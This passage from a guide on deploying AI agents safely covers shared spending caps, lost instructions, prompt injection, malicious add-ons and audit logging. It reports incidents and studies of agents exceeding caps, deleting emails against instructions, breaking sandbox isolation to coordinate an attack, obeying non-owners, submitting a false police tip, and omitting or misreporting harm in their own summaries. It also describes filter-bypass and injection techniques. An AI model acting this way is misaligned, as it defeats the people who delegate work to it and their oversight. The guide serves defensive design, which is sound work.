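Some of this overspending happened because agents didn't know about earlier payments. But in about two-thirds of the runs that exceeded the cap, the agent whose payment crossed it had already seen the earlier total. In one run, three agents had paid $15, $20 and $5, which reached the $40 cap. The billing agent looked up that total and paid another $10, and the next agent saw $50 and paid $15. Only one of the 48 agents that took a total over the cap mentioned the cap.

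The set-up encouraged overspending. The customer did not mention earlier payments, paying compensation raised an agent's satisfaction score, and checking the payment history used up most of the time allowed for some complaints. The 78% rate therefore applies to a badly designed workflow under pressure, though customer service departments do set targets of this kind. After the researchers had AI agents repair the workflow, no total exceeded the cap in 20 new runs with one model.

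The arithmetic is easy to check before agents start work. Suppose the manufacturer has five agents that can each grant suppliers up to $2,000 in credits a month, and a total budget of $5,000. Together they can spend

*5 × $2,000 = $10,000,*

which is twice the budget, without any of them exceeding its own limit. If the $2,000 limit applies to each payment and not to the month, they can spend any amount.

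The manufacturer could lower each agent's monthly limit to $5,000 / 5 = $1,000. This would keep the total within $5,000, but no agent could grant a justified credit of $1,500, even in a month when the others had spent nothing. A shared running total works better. Before each payment, the software adds the requested amount to the total already spent and refuses the payment if the sum exceeds $5,000. If two agents have each spent $2,000, a third agent's request for $2,000 fails, although it is within that agent's limit.

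The software has to check the total and record the new payment in a single step. Otherwise two agents could both see that $1,000 remains and both spend it.

### How an agent loses a stated limit

A stated limit also has to stay in the text the model receives, and it may drop out in a long session. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the personal assistant OpenClaw to her main inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 emails. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to rush to the computer it was running on.

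Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* names context compaction as the likely cause. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context. When a session grows too long, the software running the agent replaces the earlier part with a shorter summary. If the summary omits "don't action until I tell you to", the model chooses its next step as though Yue had never written it, but the agent still has permission to delete emails.

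The assistant had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. If that inbox never filled the context window, the trial could not have exposed this problem. A trial therefore needs about as much material as the real job.

Accounts of the damage differ. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page lists an attempt to delete emails, while a trade conference speaker quoted by Fortune (2026) said the entire inbox was deleted. Yue's own post described watching the deletions happen, which makes the figure of 200 deleted emails more believable than either account. The cause is less certain. Yue had also removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but wasn't sure she had found them all. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident, GPT-5.6-luna deleted nothing against instructions in 30 sessions. Either that model handles the shortened context better, or the rebuild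 lacks something that mattered in the original.

Some harnesses keep a block of standing instructions that they never summarise, and a limit is safer there than in a message at the start of a long session. But Yue needed only suggestions, so the agent could have worked with read-only access to her mail. It would then have been unable to delete anything, even if it lost the instruction.

### When the rule is present and the agent breaks it

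Agents also break limits they can still see. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, test environments that should be cut off from everything else. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later read the agents' messages. Some agents given an impossible task had looked for a way to cheat and discovered they could reach agents in other sandboxes. One set up a message board and asked for help. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack reached some of the company's internal data and credentials.

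Wang and colleagues recreated the first step of this incident, in which the agents began to coordinate. They ran 70 agents using Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, and gave half of them a task they could not finish without a key held by another agent. A line in the configuration file mentioned a message board, and no rule forbade using it. Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted a request. When the line mentioned a read-only site instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running.

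The researchers then ran 100 agents with a rule against messaging other workers. Of the 50 agents without a key, 39 posted anyway. The rule was clear and relevant, but it failed to stop most of the agents that had a reason to break it. A stronger model might obey more often. The result doesn't show that the rule made matters worse, because this run also included a sentence about scoring, which may have increased the pressure to finish. No agent passed on a key, because none of those holding keys opened the board, and the rebuild did not include the attack itself.

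As in Kanchi's experiment, agents used an option when something in their text pointed to it and otherwise left it alone. Removing the mention is worth doing, but it is weaker than enforcement because an agent may find the option by itself, as the agents at OpenAI did. Wang and colleagues advise people who build such tests to keep shared services out of the sandbox.

### How well enforced limits hold

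Wang and colleagues also compared defences across their rebuilt incidents. With defences that relied on a model, such as a written rule, labels on untrusted text or a second model watching the first, harm occurred in 26 of 198 sessions (13%). With checks on the agent's tools, the rate was about 4%. The comparison is rough because each kind of defence faced different incidents. The choice of model also mattered much more for the defences that relied on a model. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 21 of the 26 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna for none.

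The checks on tools worked less well when the researchers changed the form of the harmful action to get past them, and harm occurred in 98 of 352 sessions (28%). One check scanned outgoing messages for account balances, so the researchers requested the balances in an attached spreadsheet instead, which the check did not open. Software that tracked where data came from and restricted where it could go worked better. Harm occurred in none of 141 sessions with the original incidents and in 3 of 62 with the altered ones.

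A developer should define an enforced limit by the result it is meant to prevent. "No balances may leave the company" covers a spreadsheet of balances shared with a supplier, while "no message may contain a balance" doesn't. The first rule is harder to build, and for an agent that deals with suppliers, it may be simpler to withhold access to the balances.

### Which limits can stay in words

For each limit, the person delegating can imagine the agent breaking it once, at a bad moment, with nobody noticing until the next day. If the organisation could fix the result with acceptable effort and expense, instructing the agent to respect the limit is enough. If not, software should enforce the limit. Where a serious breach would be too hard for software to recognise, a person should take the final action. Software should also enforce any limit on a total shared by several agents, even if a breach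 could be fixed, because no single agent controls the total.

The table applies this test to the supplier-query agent, assuming for the sake of the example that it may also grant credits.

| Limit | Result of one breach | Can software recognise it? | How to apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep replies under 200 words | A supplier gets a long email | Yes | State it |
| Do not promise a payment date | A supplier expects money on the wrong day | Not reliably | State it, and have a clerk read a sample of replies |
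| Write only to the address on the supplier's record | A stranger receives invoice details | Yes | Enforce it in the mail tool |
| Never release a payment | Money goes to the wrong account | Yes | Enforce it by withholding the permission |
| Keep all agents' credits within $5,000 a month | The company overspends | Yes | Enforce it with a shared running total |
| Do not admit fault in a legal dispute | The company may lose the case | Not reliably | The agent drafts and a person sends |

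The answers depend on the organisation. A promised payment date is a nuisance to a company with plenty of cash, but a company close to its overdraft limit might move that row to the last category.

Enforced limits are worth stating too, because an agent that meets an unexplained error may look for a way around it, as the agent at PocketOS did when its credentials failed. The error message can tell the agent what to do next, for example "Refunds over $500 need a clerk. Stop and report this case."

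Someone should then try to get past each enforced limit in a test copy of the system. For a $500 refund limit, the tester would request $501, then two refunds of $450 on the same invoice. If both $450 refunds go through, the tool limits the size of each payment but not the total the agent can refund.

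## Checking what the agent will read and install

The supplier-query agent reads text from suppliers as well as from the manager who sets its limits, and it may treat something in a supplier's email or attachment as an instruction. Add-on tools bring in more text and code from outside the company. Before handing over a task, someone should list everything the agent will read or run that the company didn't write.

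### Why a model can mistake text for an instruction

Natanzi and Tang distinguish prompt injection, where an agent mistakes text it reads for an instruction, from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its safety rules. Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that developers who confuse the two often ignore injection, because they see a jailbroken chatbot as an embarrassment for its vendor.

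A well-written payroll program stores an employee's surname as data and never runs it as a command, whatever the surname contains. A language model has no such barrier between data and commands. The harness joins the manager's instructions, the tool descriptions and the supplier's email into one sequence of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. It can label where the email begins, but the labels are tokens too. Training makes a model more likely to follow them but doesn't guarantee it.

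The distinction is also unclear in the work itself. If a supplier emails to ask for a copy of invoice 4417, the request comes from an outsider, but the agent is supposed to act on it. Telling the agent to ignore every request in an email therefore can't solve the problem.

### Three properties that are dangerous together

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to content that an outsider could have written, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read an outsider's text, find private data and send it to that outsider. If any one of the three is missing, this kind of theft fails.

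Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in any one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate externally. The third property is broader than Willison's because it also covers harm that involves no disclosure, such as when an injected instruction makes the agent release a payment. If a task needs all three, Meta advises against letting the agent work unsupervised.

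The table applies the rule to the supplier-query agent and to a second agent that compares the prices of cardboard boxes on public websites.

| Property | Supplier-query agent | Price-research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reads content that outsiders can write | Yes, suppliers' emails and attachments | Yes, public websites |
| Can access private data or sensitive systems | Yes, invoices and purchase orders | No, it has no company files and no saved sign-ins |
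| Can change something or send information out | Yes, it sends email | Yes, it opens web pages and fills in forms |

Injected text could make the price-research agent report a false price or disclose whatever the manager typed into the task, so the manager should leave out the price the company pays now. The agent can't disclose the ledger because it has no access to it.

Reviewers can easily overlook some of the ways an agent sends information out or reads outside content. Willison counts any tool that can contact a website as a way to send information out, even if the tool is only meant to fetch something. Internal systems can also contain outside content. An agent that reads only the company's ledger may still be reading invoice descriptions that suppliers wrote.

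Meta suggests three ways to make an email assistant safer: let it read only messages from trusted senders, keep private data away from it, or let it send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The first two would stop the supplier-query agent from doing its job. Restricting recipients isn't enough by itself, because the supplier who wrote the harmful text may be the permitted recipient, so the manufacturer also needs to restrict what the agent reads. Before the model starts, ordinary software can match the sender's address to a supplier and open only that supplier's records. A supplier whose injected text worked would then mostly get its own invoices, although the agent could still make it false promises.

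### EchoLeak

In 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams, had a flaw that let a specially written email make Copilot disclose information from a user's files and messages, even if the user never clicked on anything in the email. Researchers at Aim Security, a start-up that sells protection for AI systems, found the flaw and called it EchoLeak. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reported that Microsoft took five months to fix it. The company tried a fix in April and found further problems in May.

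EchoLeak was a demonstration, and nobody is known to have used it against a customer. Microsoft told Goldman that customers were unaffected. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, the company's disclosure also said that nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack. Microsoft had an interest in saying both things, but Kumar and colleagues found no documented victim either.

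Customers could not have repaired Copilot themselves, but Microsoft repaired it for all of them at once. Willison notes that vendors have usually fixed such flaws promptly by closing the route through which data could leave. An organisation that builds an agent from several suppliers' tools has no vendor to fix the whole combination, so it has to check for the three properties itself.

### Agents that obeyed people other than their owners

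Outside text can also misdirect an agent without looking like an attack. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, four with the model Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account, access to a chat server and unrestricted use of the command line. Each had an owner, but other people could also write to it.

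The agents did much of what these other people asked. One gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the text of nine. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number that the team had planted in its owner's mailbox, but later handed over the whole email with the number still in it. In a third case, an agent recognised that someone was posing as its owner, but accepted the same person in a new conversation and deleted its own memory and settings files.

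In the most elaborate case, an agent took its rules from a document that someone other than its owner could edit. After that person changed the document, the agent removed people from the chat server and tried to persuade other agents to shut down.

When a researcher openly tried to inject commands, one agent refused every attempt, including more than a dozen variations on fake administrator orders. In these cases, the agents were better at refusing text that resembled an attack than requests that resembled ordinary work. In the tests of authorization described earlier, ordinary pressure likewise led to more overstepping than malicious text did.

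Shapira and colleagues attribute the failures to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a consistent representation of whom the agent serves, who else it deals with and what it owes each of them. They argue that without one, agents tend to satisfy whoever is most urgent, recent or forceful. The system prompt may name the owner, but the model can't verify that a message comes from that person. They also regard prompt injection as a structural feature of these systems, because instructions and data both reach the model as tokens.

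This explanation fits the cases, but the study didn't test it against any other. The researchers were looking for examples of failure and didn't record every failed attempt, so their cases can't show how often agents obey the wrong person. The agents also had far more access than a careful company would allow. All four failures described above involved Kimi K2.5, but the agents using Claude Opus 4.6 also ran file commands for a researcher who wasn't their owner. Whichever model the agent used, software could have prevented the email disclosures by checking who was asking before releasing the owner's mail.

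### How current models respond to injected text

Wang and colleagues provide the rates that *Agents of Chaos* lacks. They rebuilt twelve publicly reported injection exploits on commercial products, including EchoLeak, and ran them with five current models. Harm occurred in 2 of 180 sessions. In about a third of the sessions with logs, the injected text never reached the model, so those sessions did not test its resistance. Dividing the 2 harmful sessions by only the 108 in which the text is known to have reached the model still gives a rate of about 2%.

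A more serious problem is that some of the rebuilds lacked features of the original product that had helped the exploit succeed. The researchers later reran eight of the exploits, restoring any such features that were missing. GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, then caused harm at least once in five of the eight, while the current models each did so in anywhere from none to four. The figure of 2 in 180 is therefore too optimistic for a real product. EchoLeak was among the few exploits that never succeeded in the rebuilds, even with older models.

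The results for all the replications with injected text, including those not based on a public exploit, differ widely between models. The table compares them with the results for malicious or altered add-ons.

| Model | Sessions with harm, injected text (43 replications) | Sessions with harm, malicious or altered add-on (13 replications) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 7% | 49% |
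| GPT-5.6-sol | 9% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28% | 67% |

The choice of model matters for an agent that reads outside content, but it offers much less protection against a bad add-on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 sessions with injected text, yet it caused harm in most of its sessions with a bad add-on.

### Why resistance to injected text does not cover add-ons

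An add-on may be a connector, which gives the agent access to another system, or a "skill", which is a package of instructions and sometimes scripts for a particular kind of job. When a user asks for an add-on, the agent is right to install it, follow its set-up steps and rely on its description. An agent trained to distrust commands in a stranger's email has less reason to distrust an add-on that its user chose.

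The harm may also happen where the model can't see it. Suppose the manufacturer installs a mail connector that secretly copies every message to the connector's developer. The agent writes the correct reply to the correct supplier, but the connector's code also sends the copy. Every email would leak even if the model never followed an injected instruction. When Wang and colleagues tested a similar connector with GPT-5.6-luna, harm occurred in all 30 sessions and in none of the 30 control sessions.

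For the same reason, the rates of 49% to 73% partly measure the add-ons. In two of the replications, any email the agent sent counted as harm, so no model could have done the job safely. The rates also don't measure how many add-ons are malicious. Of the 72 cases of real harm in the researchers' collection, at most nine could have come from a bad component, since the rest had other causes. Add-ons are still worth checking, because a company chooses them and can inspect them before the agent starts.

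### Approving a version instead of a name

Approval often applies to an add-on's name. If IT approves "Supplier Mail Connector" in March and its author changes it in June, the approval still holds because the name is the same, even though nobody has reviewed the new contents.

The alternative is to approve the exact contents. Software calculates a hash, a short code derived from the text or file, and stores it with the approval. If anyone changes one character, the code no longer matches and the software blocks the add-on until someone reviews it again. Wang and colleagues tested this on a tool whose description changed after approval. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval was tied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it was tied to a hash of the description, checked at every call.

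That hash covered only the description. If a connector runs on its author's server, the author can change what it does without changing the description, and the hash will still match. A company can avoid this by running a fixed copy of the code on its own machines. But the fixed copy could have been malicious from the start, so someone has to find out who wrote the add-on and what it does before approving it. Each update then needs another review, which takes staff time and can delay security fixes.

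OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends using skills that the organisation owns and that have known reviewers, rather than unvetted downloads. It also advises companies to record what each connector is expected to do, and to block any new action that an update adds until the connector's owner has reviewed it. Reviewers should also consider add-ons in combination. A connector to the company's file store may be harmless on its own, but adding it to the price-research agent would give that agent all three dangerous properties.

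### Should an agent work with outside content at all?

Some people conclude that prompt injection makes agents unfit for any work that involves outside content. The case for this is that nobody can list all the ways to phrase a harmful instruction, and an attacker can keep trying. Willison is scornful of products that claim to stop 95% of attacks, since an attacker who sends 100 messages would get five past such a filter. The same reasoning applies to a resistant model. If each attempt succeeded independently with the probability of 2 in 180 from the rebuilt exploits, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

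*1 − (1 − 2/180)^100 ≈ 67%.*

Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses a text once will often refuse it again. But an attacker can vary the text, so a low success rate per attempt offers little protection when a single success would do serious harm.

This argument supports a narrower conclusion than a ban on outside content. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison calls the three-part combination "a nasty security hole" and advises avoiding it. The price-research agent passes his test even though it reads only outside content.

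OpenAI takes the more permissive view that such work can be acceptable if independent controls limit what the agent can do. OpenAI sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its guide doesn't ask companies to trust the model. The guide calls instructions alone a weak defence and tells companies to treat whatever the agent reads as untrusted. In one example, an agent reads customer cases and drafts replies, and each reply must pass a separate check before it goes out. The guide warns that the agent could still disclose data by another permitted route, so the company also has to limit what the agent can read.

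The permissive view is better where the restrictions are actually enforced, because they limit what an attacker can gain from a successful attack. If the supplier-query agent can open only one supplier's records and reply only to that supplier, even 100 attempts should not produce another supplier's prices. A model that resists attacks, even imperfectly, is then useful for making wrong or manipulated replies less frequent. The restrictions don't address the agent's own mistakes, which caused most of the real harm in the incident reports.

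The permission tests described earlier, in which a colleague uses the agent's account directly, should also cover these restrictions. The colleague should try to open a second supplier's invoice and to send a message to an unlisted address. If either attempt works, the agent still has all three properties, even if it refuses every injected instruction in a trial. An agent that reads the accounts manager's whole mailbox, searches all the company's files and browses the web freely would fail this test and should not run unattended with any current model.

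## Checking that the agent's actions are recorded and noticed

The supplier-query agent can pass every check described so far and still tell a supplier that an invoice has been paid when it hasn't. The company can send a correction if a clerk sees the reply that afternoon, but if nobody sees it, the agent may give other suppliers the same wrong answer for weeks. Instrumentation means the logs, traces and alerts that show what an agent did, under whose authority and with what effect. It affects how many errors build up before someone stops them, though it doesn't make errors rarer.

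### How slow detection multiplies a small error

Suppose the agent takes 200 actions a day and gets 0.5% of them wrong, which is one bad action a day. If detection takes 60 days, the number that builds up is

*actions per day × error rate × days until detection = 200 × 0.005 × 60 = 60.*

If detection takes one day, the number is 1. Halving the detection time helps as much as halving the error rate, and a company usually has more control over detection time.

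The formula assumes that errors arrive steadily and that whoever notices one stops the rest. It also leaves out the work of finding and correcting earlier errors. If a clerk discovers on day 60 that the agent has been misreading credit notes, someone has to find the other 59 bad actions among 12,000. That may take an afternoon if the records show which actions involved a credit note, but if they show only that the agent's account was active, someone has to check all 12,000.

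Reading a random sample of the agent's actions each day shortens the wait before an error is noticed. Suppose one of each day's 200 actions is wrong. A clerk who reads 20 of them, and recognises any error she reads, has a one-in-ten chance each day of finding it, so she will find her first error after about ten days on average. If she reads only five, it will take about 40 days.

Fast detection helps most with harm that accumulates, such as the Azure bill that a developer found after six months. It helps much less when a single action does all the damage at once, as at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

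### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. It filled in the page's tip form, indicating that it might have information about a case. The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

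The tip did little damage, because it was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached the police. The delay in discovering it is more worrying. The website had stored the submission, and Anthropic must have kept some record of the session, since it could later identify the model, the date and the task. Yet Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026). If so, most of the 81 days between the tip and the call to the police passed before anyone noticed it.

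Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour and says the known cases had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This prevents a repeat in those tests even if detection gets no faster.

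The people an agent harms may not notice either. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic, none of the organisations had detected the intrusions before being told. A company therefore can't rely on complaints to learn of its agent's mistakes.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic found the three break-ins by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, which are the full texts of sessions. The search missed a fourth break-in, from January, because it overlooked some sessions that had internet access. Staff found it in August while preparing transcripts for METR, when Anthropic had already held the evidence for about seven months.

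OpenAI made a similar disclosure on 16 September, reporting six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour found during training or evaluation over the preceding months (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior*). In one, an agent uploaded files to the internet without asking the user, to get a web citation. The cases also included attempts to conceal mistakes and fabricate data, according to *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News). An agent that does either can appear to have finished its task, so a company that reviews only failed tasks will miss such behaviour.

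### Why the agent's own report is not enough

An agent can leave harm out of the summary it writes at the end of a task, which is the easiest place to learn what it did. Wang and colleagues compared these summaries with what had happened to the files, records and mail in their rebuilt incidents. Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions (57%), and GPT-5.6-luna's did so in 18 of 49 (37%). These figures cover only sessions that went wrong, which are the ones a manager most needs to hear about.

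An agent can leave damage out of its report without meaning to hide it. In many of the rebuilt incidents, the agent hadn't recognised the hazard. An agent that wiped live records by running tests may truthfully report that the tests passed, so telling it to be honest would not fix the omission.

A manager can ask a clerk the next day why he sent an email and usually get a useful answer. An agent can draw only on what the harness saved from the session, and its explanation may be no more reliable than the apology from Replit's agent. Records kept outside the agent are better evidence. For the supplier-query agent, these are the mail server's log of sent messages and the accounts system's history of changes.

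The governance staff Elsayed and Jones interviewed also value records of the agent's written reasoning, which were described as a "gold-mine" for debugging. These records can help an investigator find where the work went wrong. But the model produced the reasoning too, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. Wang and colleagues used transcripts only to establish what an agent had seen before it acted.

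### Failures that users expect to miss

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities where people discuss AI tools. They used a language model to find 4,367 posts in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user didn't expect. These posts contained 6,623 failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 kinds. The most common, at 15.4%, was continuing to run without making progress. Another 10.3% were false reports of the agent's own actions. One user found that an agent had not changed one of the 15 files it reported changing. Another user measured a support agent on how quickly it resolved tickets, and the agent began marking tickets resolved before customers had confirmed that they were.

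The researchers then surveyed 73 experienced users. Each read short scenarios showing five of the 23 kinds of failure and rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Failures rated more serious tended to be rated harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing (−1 would mean exactly opposite orders). Failures that were both serious and hard to notice included bypassing a security control, taking a consequential step without asking, and reporting work the agent hadn't done.

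These ratings measure what people expect to notice rather than what they actually catch, and only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure. Participants may also have judged some as more severe because they seemed hidden. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on users to spot the worst errors.

Only 1 of 14 survey participants said they had experienced an agent exposing private information. People can report only the failures they notice, so this failure may be rare or it may go unnoticed. A manager who has heard no complaints about an agent likewise can't tell whether its failures are rare or unnoticed.

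The manager should also get more useful answers by asking about a specific failure, such as "Has the agent ever said it sent something that you couldn't find?", than by asking "Any problems with the agent?" At the start of the survey, participants had to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the kind the researchers were studying, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 kinds. After participants had read the scenarios, each of the 23 kinds was familiar to at least one of them from experience.

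### Where the trail breaks

Ordinary logs can be accurate and still not show what happened. Suppose the accounts manager asks the supplier-query agent to tell a supplier why invoice 4417 is unpaid, and at the same time a purchasing clerk asks it to confirm with that supplier how many boxes arrived. The next day the supplier calls about an email that promised payment for all 440 boxes, 40 more than the company had ordered. Someone has to find out which request led to that email.

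| Time | System | What its log contains |
|---|---|---|
| 10:03:10 | Accounts | Account "supplier-agent" opened invoice 4417 |
| 10:03:12 | Warehouse | Account "supplier-agent" opened delivery 8812 |
| 10:03:20 | Accounts | Account "supplier-agent" opened purchase order 2290 |
| 10:03:24 | Warehouse | Account "supplier-agent" opened delivery 8812 |
| 10:03:41 | Mail | The supplier-query mailbox sent a message to the supplier |
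| 10:03:52 | Mail | The supplier-query mailbox sent a message to the supplier |

The trail first breaks in the accounts system, where the log identifies the agent's account but not whose request it was working on. The warehouse log has a delivery number but no invoice or request number, so nothing links either lookup to the manager or the clerk. The mail log doesn't even show that the agent sent the messages, because clerks use the same mailbox. Both requests ran within the same minute, so the times don't show which request each action belonged to.

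Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove that better analysis of such logs can't solve this problem in general. If no log records which request an action served, different assignments of actions to requests produce exactly the same logs. If each of the two requests led to at least one of the six actions above, there are

*2^6 − 2 = 62*

ways to divide the actions between them. The proof is short, because it starts by assuming that the logs leave this information out. In practice, an investigator could rule out many of the 62 by common sense, since only the manager asked about invoice 4417. But the delivery lookups and the emails could belong to either request.

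Many developers use tracing, which gives steps a shared number when one triggers another. Mishra and Sharad point out that tracing records what caused an action but not whose authority it used. If the agent looks up two records in parallel, or tries again after an error, the steps may end up in separate traces even though they serve one request. Session numbers have a similar weakness, because helper agents and retries can start new sessions.

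### Recording whose authority an action used

Mishra and Sharad's solution is a gateway, a piece of software between the agent and its tools. When the manager makes a request, the gateway confirms her identity and issues a request number tied to her. Every tool call then passes through the gateway, which records that number and describes the action in common terms such as "read", "write" or "share". A helper agent gets its own number, linked to the manager's. If a call arrives without a number, the gateway records the request as unknown.

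The agent can't choose the number, because a faulty or malicious agent could then attribute its actions to someone else's request. In the example, a search for the manager's number would return every step taken for her, including the email if it was sent for her.

To test ordinary methods of matching actions to requests, the researchers simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, with trace numbers on 60% to 80% of the actions. Grouping actions by trace typically recovered only 6% of a request's actions when agents worked in several systems in parallel, and 4% when agents retried failed steps. It did much better when agents started helpers, but only because each request in that part of the simulation happened to produce one connected trace. Grouping by time usually recovered all of a request's actions but could mix in actions from other requests.

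The gateway's perfect score is less informative, since its records supplied the correct answers for the test. The gateway also covers only the actions that pass through it. The researchers chose simulation settings to strain the ordinary methods, so the 4% and 6% don't show how those methods would perform in a typical company. The researchers work for Splunk, which sells software for searching logs.

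A small company can get much of the benefit without a separate gateway. The harness already carries out every tool call, so a developer can have it record each one with the request number and the name of the person who asked.

### What each record must hold

Mishra and Sharad require seven fields in the record of each action: the time, a number for the action, the request number, the person, the agent, the tool and the kind of action. These fields show who authorised a change but not how to undo it. A record with only these fields might show that a manager's agent wrote to the accounts system, but not which invoice it changed or what the invoice contained before.

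Other sources suggest further details to record. Elsayed and Jones's interviewees wanted to know which permissions were active when the agent acted. In their survey of 370 executives, 76.1% rated clear audit trails as critical or highly critical, though both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Wang and colleagues found that public incident reports seldom include the model version, its instructions or the tool output just before the harm. They couldn't reproduce some incidents because details like these were missing, and a company without them would have the same trouble testing a fix.

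| Each record should hold | Example for the disputed email | What it lets staff find out |
|---|---|---|
| Time and action number | 10:03:41, action 5518 | When it happened |
| Request number, and the parent request if a helper acted | Request 731, no parent | Which task it served |
| Person who made the request | The accounts manager | Who authorized the work |
| Agent, model version and version of the instructions | Supplier-query agent, June instructions | Whether the same set-up is still running |
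| Permissions active at the time | Read invoices, send mail to suppliers | Whether the agent had more access than it needed |
| System, action and exact item | Mail, sent, message 90311 | What it acted on |
| Contents before and after | A copy of the message | What changed and what to restore or correct |
| Result reported by the system | Accepted by the mail server | Whether the action took effect |
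| What the agent had read just before | The delivery record for 440 boxes | What may have led to the mistake |

An agent may do things that the person who made the request didn't authorize. The manager in the example asked for an explanation, not a promise to pay for extra boxes. The record therefore needs to let readers find her original instruction as well as her name.

The records should be somewhere the agent can't change or delete them. Otherwise one command could delete both the data and the log, just as one command deleted both PocketOS's data and its backups.

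### Making sure someone looks

A complete record is of little use if nobody reads it until a supplier calls about a problem. A named person should receive alerts about the agent and be able to stop it. Simple limits on running time, spending or the number of deletions in an hour will catch some failures early. One Reddit user in Mittal and colleagues' collection reported that an agent had apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. An alert after ten minutes without progress would have reached a person much sooner.

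Another useful alert goes off when an agent takes a new kind of action. Mishra and Sharad describe an agent asked to summarise a company's quarterly sales. It reads the sales file and searches customer records, then opens a table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown in a widely read chat channel. Each step may be within its permissions, but opening the pay table and posting to the channel are new kinds of action for this request, and nobody has approved a wider task. Mishra and Sharad don't measure how often such an alert would be wrong.

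False alarms can make an alert useless. Suppose an alert catches the one bad action in a day's 200 but also flags 5% of the 199 good ones. The clerk then gets about ten false alarms for each real error, and will probably stop reading the alerts carefully. It is better to reserve alerts for actions that would do serious damage if left uncorrected, and check the rest by random sample.

### Log volume and staff privacy

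Storing basic records costs little. Mishra and Sharad's take 588 bytes per action, compared with 341 for an ordinary log entry, so an agent that takes 200 actions a day would produce

*200 × 588 × 365 ≈ 43 million bytes a year,*

or about 43 MB. In a small trial, the gateway added less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of tool calls. The researchers expect higher costs in large systems, and copies of messages and full transcripts take much more space.

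Reading the records takes far more work than keeping them. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Few companies could have people read 9.2 million transcripts, so large deployments will need software to choose what people see. That software can miss things, as Anthropic's first search did, so staff should also read some sessions that it didn't flag.

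Detailed logs also record the people who use the agent. A manager could use request numbers to count the queries each clerk handles, and a full transcript may contain a remark about a colleague or a question about sick leave. If staff think their employer is reading everything, they may use a personal account instead, and the company will have no record of that work.

Mishra and Sharad's records avoid part of this problem because they leave out prompts and the contents of documents. But without that text, it's often impossible to tell why an agent made a mistake. A reasonable compromise is to keep the basic records for as long as the company might need to correct an error, and to delete full transcripts after a few weeks unless someone is investigating an incident. Only a few people should be able to open the transcripts, and the system should record each time they do. The company should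 tell staff what it keeps and rule out using it to judge their performance. Depending on the country, it may have to consult them first.

Transcripts can also contain passwords that the agent read while working. Software should remove these before storing the transcript, or the log becomes another place where an agent can find them.

### Reconstructing a past action

The best way to test the records is to choose a past action and see whether staff can explain it. The tester should choose it from the system the agent changed, such as the sent-mail folder or the accounts system's history, and not from the agent's own log. The most important actions to find are those missing from the agent's log, and a tester who starts from that log can't find them.

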